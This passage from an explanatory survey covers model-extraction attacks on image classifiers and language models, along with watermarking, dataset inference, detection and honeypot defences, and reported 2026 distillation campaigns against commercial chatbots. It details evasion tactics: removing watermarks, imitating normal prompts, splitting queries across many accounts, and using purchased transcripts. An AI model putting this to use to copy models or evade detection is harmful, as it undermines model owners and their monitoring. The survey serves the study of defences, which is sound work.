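| MEA-Defender | 61.8% | 42.8% | 69.4% | 15.6% |
| Neural Honeytrace | 65.0% | 71.8% | 52.8% | 53.8% |

The added loss weakened the two marks that owners plant during training, sometimes severely. It didn't weaken Neural Honeytrace, even when the attacker queried with the victim's own training data, where the rate was 28.8%. The Neural Honeytrace results are encouraging for the owner, but the paper reports no test with fewer than 5,000 queries, and S4L doesn't train the substitute on pseudo-labels.

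None of these papers reports testing whether a mark would carry over to a substitute trained with MixMatch and 250 queries, and the result is hard to predict. Only the service's 250 answers could carry the mark. The other labels are the substitute's own predictions, which MixMatch sharpens, shrinking the small probabilities that carry the trend. In the earlier example, sharpening reduced the probability of frog from 0.10 to 0.02. However, if the service had switched one of the 250 labels to the marked class, training might spread that label to many similar images, which could strengthen the mark.

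An attacker might also try to remove the mark. *Entangled Watermarks* argues that this would take data labelled by someone other than the victim, and an attacker with such data could train a model without stealing one. Semi-supervised learning reduces the amount of labelled data needed to remove the mark. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) reports earlier research in which unlabelled data reduced this amount greatly, though it adds that suitable unlabelled data is hard to collect. That research concerned an attacker who already had the marked model's weights. The argument in *Entangled Watermarks* still holds for a ten-class task, because a few hundred good labels are enough to train a model without the victim. With many classes or specialist labels, an attacker might have enough labelled data to remove a mark but not enough to train a model without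 the victim.

### Telling theft from independent training

*Dataset inference* needs no planted mark. It relies on training examples tending to lie further from a network's boundaries between classes than new examples do. The owner measures this distance, or margin, by adding increasing random noise to an image until the suspect model changes its answer. If the margins are larger for the owner's training images than for new ones, the owner concludes that the suspect model derives from the owner's data. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, note that measuring 100 images can take 30,000 queries.

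*Dataset Inference* (2021) supports the method by analysing a simple linear classifier. Each input consists of a signal shared by its class and $D$ random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$. Training adds up the inputs, each multiplied by its class label (+1 or −1), so the weights contain every training example's random numbers. When the classifier scores a training example, the example's random numbers are multiplied by their copies in the weights, which adds $D\sigma^2$ to the margin on average. A new example's random numbers are unrelated to the weights, so they add zero on average. This difference doesn't shrink as the training set grows.

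Szyller and colleagues show that the random variation around that average does grow. If the victim has $m$ training images and the owner tests $k$ of them, the chance of wrongly accusing a linear model trained on separate data from the same distribution is

$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac12\sqrt{\frac{kD}{2m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $D=10$ and $m=50{,}000$, the chance is 49% if the owner tests 10 images, 31% with 10,000 and 13% with all of them. A larger $D$ would help, but under their assumptions a classifier with $D=1{,}000$ can't be right more than about 62% of the time. They extend the argument to non-linear models, and their experiments with such models also produced confident false accusations.

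These false accusations matter when defending against attackers who have in-distribution data, because an honest competitor looks much like such an attacker. Suppose two firms photograph similar products and label their images separately. Neither has copied the other, but their models may behave similarly enough for dataset inference to flag one as stolen.

If the attacker trains on the victim's training images, the test should find larger margins on them, whether the labels came from the victim or from people. Those margins are evidence that someone used the images, which is useful if the images were private. If they came from the open web, a rival could have lawfully gathered the same images, labelled 250 by hand and trained on the rest with FixMatch. There is no obvious way to use dataset inference to distinguish that rival from someone who sent the 250 images to the victim.

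An attacker can also hide the evidence of theft. Szyller and colleagues considered an attacker who had the victim's dataset and trained on it with adversarial examples, which evens out the margins. They chose this attacker because direct use of the dataset should be the easiest kind of theft to detect. The test missed the theft, but the attacker's model lost about 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The attack did not use semi-supervised learning. Since MixMatch also smooths the boundaries between classes, it might hide some of the same evidence without that loss of accuracy.

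## Whether the distinction holds for language-model services

An attacker copying a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can simply write questions for it, whereas copying an image classifier requires finding suitable photographs. Almost every attacker can therefore send the same sort of queries, or *prompts*, as ordinary users, which makes the attack hard to detect. The argument that a well-supplied attacker has little left to steal is also weaker here, because the answers are the expensive part of the data, and even an attacker with a million prompts still lacks them.

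### What the attacker holds

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. This text needs no labelling because the next word serves as the label. An attacker who had all of this text could train a model without the victim, but would have to pay for a great deal of computing. Starting from a public model already trained this way is much cheaper. After this first stage, developers train their models further on example answers and on ratings of the model's own answers. Both kinds of data are expensive to produce and mostly private.

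For most attackers, in-distribution data means prompts like those users send. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, contains many such prompts. Realistic prompts for a specialised service, such as one that helps bank staff review loans, would be harder to collect, though an attacker who knows the subject could write plausible ones.

### What a written answer contains

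A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. If the victim answers prompt $q$ with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the attacker trains the substitute to reduce

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\hat f\big(y_t\mid q,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss for hard labels, summed over the answer's tokens. A 300-token answer therefore provides 300 hard labels, each for a slightly different input.

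The substitute could already predict many of those labels, so it learns little from them. A token that the substitute gave probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information. If the substitute gave every token a probability of 0.7, the answer would carry about 154 bits, while a hard label from a ten-class classifier carries at most 3.3 on average. Some of those bits are useless to an attacker, such as those that reflect the victim's choice of "large" over "big". Others show how the victim breaks up a problem or which fact it uses, which a class label can't show.

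Written answers also cost more than labels to get from people. Shafran and colleagues' labelling-oracle argument is that an attacker could pay people instead of querying the victim. Someone can label a photograph of a cat in five seconds, but might need ten minutes to write out the solution to a maths problem. At $30 an hour, that is $5 an answer. If the victim charged one cent per answer, querying it instead would save the attacker almost $1,250 on 250 answers, compared with less than $10 on 250 labels in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. These prices are illustrative, but the difference would still be large at quite different prices. Shafran and colleagues' text experiment doesn't test this, because their MNLI classifier returned one of three labels.

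The argument still partly holds where a public model answers nearly as well as the victim. An attacker could then collect answers from the public model without needing permission or being noticed, and would need the victim only for prompts the public model gets wrong.

### Six attacks under the same conditions

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model. The victim was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a public model with 70 billion weights. Every substitute started as an 8-billion-weight model from the same family. The attackers could know the victim's subject area and model family, but not its weights or private training data, and they received only its text, without token probabilities.

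Each attacker had 1,000 queries. Most drew their prompts from a pool of 100,000, of which 80% came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the rest from eleven public collections of questions on subjects such as maths and science. The researchers kept only the questions, so every answer came from the victim model.

In the table, accuracy is the average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Similarity measures how close the substitute's answers are to the victim's on 3,000 other prompts, from about 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

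| Attack | How it works | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains on the victim's answers as given | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Puts prompts into templates and keeps only the answer text | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Expands a few starting questions with templates and follow-ups | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | Compares the victim's answers with the substitute's own attempts | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
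| SODA | Trains the substitute to prefer the victim's answers to its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| GAD | Trains a second network to tell the two models' answers apart | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The elaborate methods did no better than simply training on the answers. But it is hard to tell from the accuracy figures how much any attacker stole, because Liu and colleagues give no score for the substitute before it was trained on the answers. They tested four of the attacks with different numbers of queries, and none gained as much as a percentage point when the number rose from 100 to 10,000. SeqKD went from 60.7% to 60.5%, and SODA gained about half a point, while QEDKS lost about two points and Model Leeching about five. The most likely explanation is that the substitute already had most of this ability from its earlier training.

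With 10,000 queries, SeqKD's similarity to the victim fell to 0.139 and its repetition rose to 0.464. More of the victim's answers are unlikely to make a well-trained copy less like the victim. The researchers used the same design for the trainable part of the substitute at every budget, without tuning it, so the drop in similarity may reflect poor training settings rather than a limit on extraction.

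Model Leeching hints at what an owner might gain by returning short answers without the working, which resembles withholding class probabilities from an attacker who is copying an image classifier. Its substitute scored 77.5% on a set of school maths problems, seven points below SeqKD's, but did almost five points better on multiple-choice questions across many subjects. The comparison is loose because Model Leeching also used different prompts, a higher learning rate and two passes through the data instead of one.

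### Prompts without answers

Like unlabelled images, prompts are plentiful and come without the victim's output. They are harder to learn from because similar prompts often have different answers, whereas an attacker can apply one image's class label to similar images. "What is 17 times 23?" and "What is 17 times 24?" differ by one character, but their answers are 391 and 408. A worked solution to one might teach the substitute a method that applies to both, but the attacker can't reuse its answer for the other.

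An attacker could still adapt pseudo-labelling to text. The substitute could attempt an unanswered maths problem ten times, and the attacker could keep a solution if eight attempts reached the same result. For a programming task, the attacker could run the code. Essays and advice have no such check, because two good answers may have hardly a sentence in common. As with images, a mistake that the substitute makes consistently would pass as a confident answer.

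LoRD, SODA and GAD come part of the way, since they train on the substitute's own writing as well as the victim's. SODA uses a method called direct preference optimisation. If $y$ is the victim's answer to a prompt, $y'$ the substitute's own, and $\hat f_0$ the substitute before this stage, the loss is

$$L=-\log s\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\hat f(y\mid q)}{\hat f_0(y\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\hat f(y'\mid q)}{\hat f_0(y'\mid q)}\right),\qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

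with $\beta=0.1$ in the benchmark. Training lowers the loss by making the victim's answer more likely relative to the substitute's. This requires the victim's answer to every prompt, so it isn't semi-supervised in the sense that MixMatch is. None of the six attacks trained on the roughly 99,000 prompts in the pool that the victim hadn't answered, and the benchmark therefore can't show whether doing so would help.

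In another sense, all six attackers already benefited from unlabelled data, because they started from public language models. This is like the pretraining step in Genç's image attack, except that somebody else had already done the pretraining.

### Defences tested across attacks

Liu and colleagues tested ten defences with a different pair of public models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the victim and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as the substitute. They used only three of the benchmark's six attacks in these tests: SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA.

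Three of the defences, MMD, PRADA and SEAT, look for unusual prompts in batches of 50. The researchers set the thresholds so that each defence should flag about 5% of normal batches.

| Detector | SeqKD batches flagged | QEDKS batches flagged | Normal batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

MMD and SEAT flagged every batch from QEDKS, which generated 997 questions from three starting ones, but almost none from SeqKD, whose prompts came mostly from real conversations. The same pattern appeared with images. The test is weaker evidence that the detectors would not flag ordinary customers, because it included only four normal batches. A detector that wrongly flagged a third of normal batches would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the four.

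Three other defences alter the answers to make them worse for training. ADS uses a stand-in model's gradients to help choose tokens, much as prediction poisoning uses such gradients for images. DOGe retrains a model's last layer so that a substitute learns less from its answers, and Trace Rewriting has a model reword the whole answer. The table shows how many percentage points each defence raised or lowered the substitute's accuracy.

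| Attack | Similarity with no defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.019 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | 0.142 | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | 0.043 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only Trace Rewriting lowered accuracy in all three attacks, by less than a point each time. But the defences had little to prevent in these tests, because even without a defence, the answers from the SeqKD and SODA substitutes were about as similar to the victim's as unrelated text would be. The benchmark also doesn't measure how much the altered answers would bother a customer.

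The remaining four defences try to prove theft afterwards, and none did so reliably. Three of them plant watermarks in the answers. One of these, Radioactivity, appeared to detect its watermark in the QEDKS substitute, with odds of about one in 40 million that the result was due to chance. The odds were practically the same for a QEDKS substitute trained only on answers without the watermark, so an owner relying on Radioactivity could have made a false accusation with great confidence.

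DuFFin compares a suspect model's answers with the victim's on 508 test questions, without planting anything. Copies should score higher than other models, but they did so in only two of twelve comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored highest, although the researchers count it as unrelated to the victim. It comes from the same model family as the victim.

### A trap for curious attackers

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, June 2026) describes a defence that wastes the attacker's queries. For each field, the owner prepares a *knowledge honeypot* of 1,500 topics, such as the medical theory of the four humours. The facts in it are true but have no practical use. When an account looks suspicious, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of these topics to its normal answer. If the attacker asks about that topic, the answer mentions three more.

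The service calculates a suspicion score for the account's query number $t$ as

$$s_t=0.2+0.15\,\ell_t+0.15\,k_t+\min\!\Big(0.35,\;0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\Big)$$

where $\ell_t$ is 1 if the query has at least eight tokens, $k_t$ measures the use of words such as "define" and "explain", and $B$ is the attacker's query budget. The added sentences begin when the score passes 0.6. A real owner wouldn't know $B$ and would have to guess it.

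The victim was GPT-4.1, a commercial model from OpenAI, and the attacker sent 500 queries. Across five sets of medical, financial and legal questions, the defence reduced the substitute's average agreement with the victim from 44.0% to 37.8%. It flagged none of 8,242 normal queries.

That result is for an attacker who reads each answer, picks out unfamiliar terms and asks about them next. Dai and Dong also tested attackers who choose their prompts in other ways, using one set of medical exam questions.

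| How the attacker chooses prompts | Queries spent on useless topics | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows up terms in the answers | 75.5% | 7.8 points |
| Picks from a fixed pool, by the substitute's uncertainty | 29.8% | 4.4 points |
| Uses a list fixed in advance | 20.0% | 2.7 points |
| Writes prompts to suit the substitute's weaknesses | 15.5% | 2.6 points |
| Imitates normal questions | 7.7% | 0.9 points |

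For the attacker who imitated normal questions, the loss was smaller than its 1.1-point margin of error. The defence flagged only 15% of that attacker's sessions, and an attacker who doesn't follow up terms in the answers has no reason to ask about the four humours anyway. An attacker who did follow up the terms could do nearly as well by splitting the queries among 20 sessions, which cut the loss to 1.1 points.

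Under the published formula, a query with fewer than eight tokens and no keywords can't score above 0.55, so it should never set off the defence. Yet the paper reports that an attacker who shortened the queries and avoided the keywords still set it off after 14 queries. Either the attacker didn't fully avoid both signals, or the tested system differed from the formula.

### Alleged copying of commercial models

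In 2026, US companies and government agencies accused Chinese companies of extraction on a far larger scale than in any experiment. The accusers call it *distillation*, the general term for training one model on another's outputs. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first accusations of 2026 in February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Particle News's summary, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, and the prompts concentrated on complex reasoning, coding and software tool use. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered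 the story. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access limits to harvest answers.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group behind the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's responses. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic alleged in a letter to two US senators that the operators had over 28.8 million conversations with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to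 hold back China's progress and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation.

The alleged total had grown by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026 and, according to ThePrint, accuses seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges and targeted Claude's *chain of thought*, the working a model writes out before its final answer.

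Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but three US agencies have made similar allegations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six companies and alleges that they extracted billions of tokens from US models. At least one detail must be wrong, because it says DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.

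If the figures are roughly correct, these attackers were not trying to limit their queries. The June allegation involves 2,880 times as many exchanges as the benchmark's largest budget. A few hundred answers can be enough to copy a ten-class image classifier, but a company trying to match a general-purpose model needs good answers on thousands of subjects. At $5 each, 28.8 million written answers would cost $144 million, so copying could save a great deal of money even after paying for the accounts.

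The large total also needn't make any one account stand out. Spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, 28.8 million conversations come to about 26 per account per day, which a busy programmer might easily reach. D-ADD's argument that splitting an attack among thousands of accounts would cost too much seems doubtful for attackers with this much money.

Owners have therefore used evidence other than the prompts. Particle News reports that Anthropic linked accounts through their internet addresses, request records and shared infrastructure, then tightened its account checks and gave its findings to other companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records across companies. These signals can expose an attacker whose prompts look normal, unless the attacker can disguise the accounts too.

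The agencies also advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect copying. This output-based defence can single out copiers only as accurately as the companies can detect them. The agencies add that the accused companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

Some of the alleged methods rely on prompts from real use, so the owner has no suspicious prompts to find. ClawBeat lists three: laboratories fed their own models' conversations with users into Claude, secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, and bought transcripts from resellers. Purchased transcripts are the hardest to guard against. When a laboratory buys a genuine customer's conversation, the customer's query is also the attacker's, so the owner can't falsify the attacker's answer without falsifying the customer's. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities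 over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also singles out purchased transcripts as harder to stop than direct attacks.
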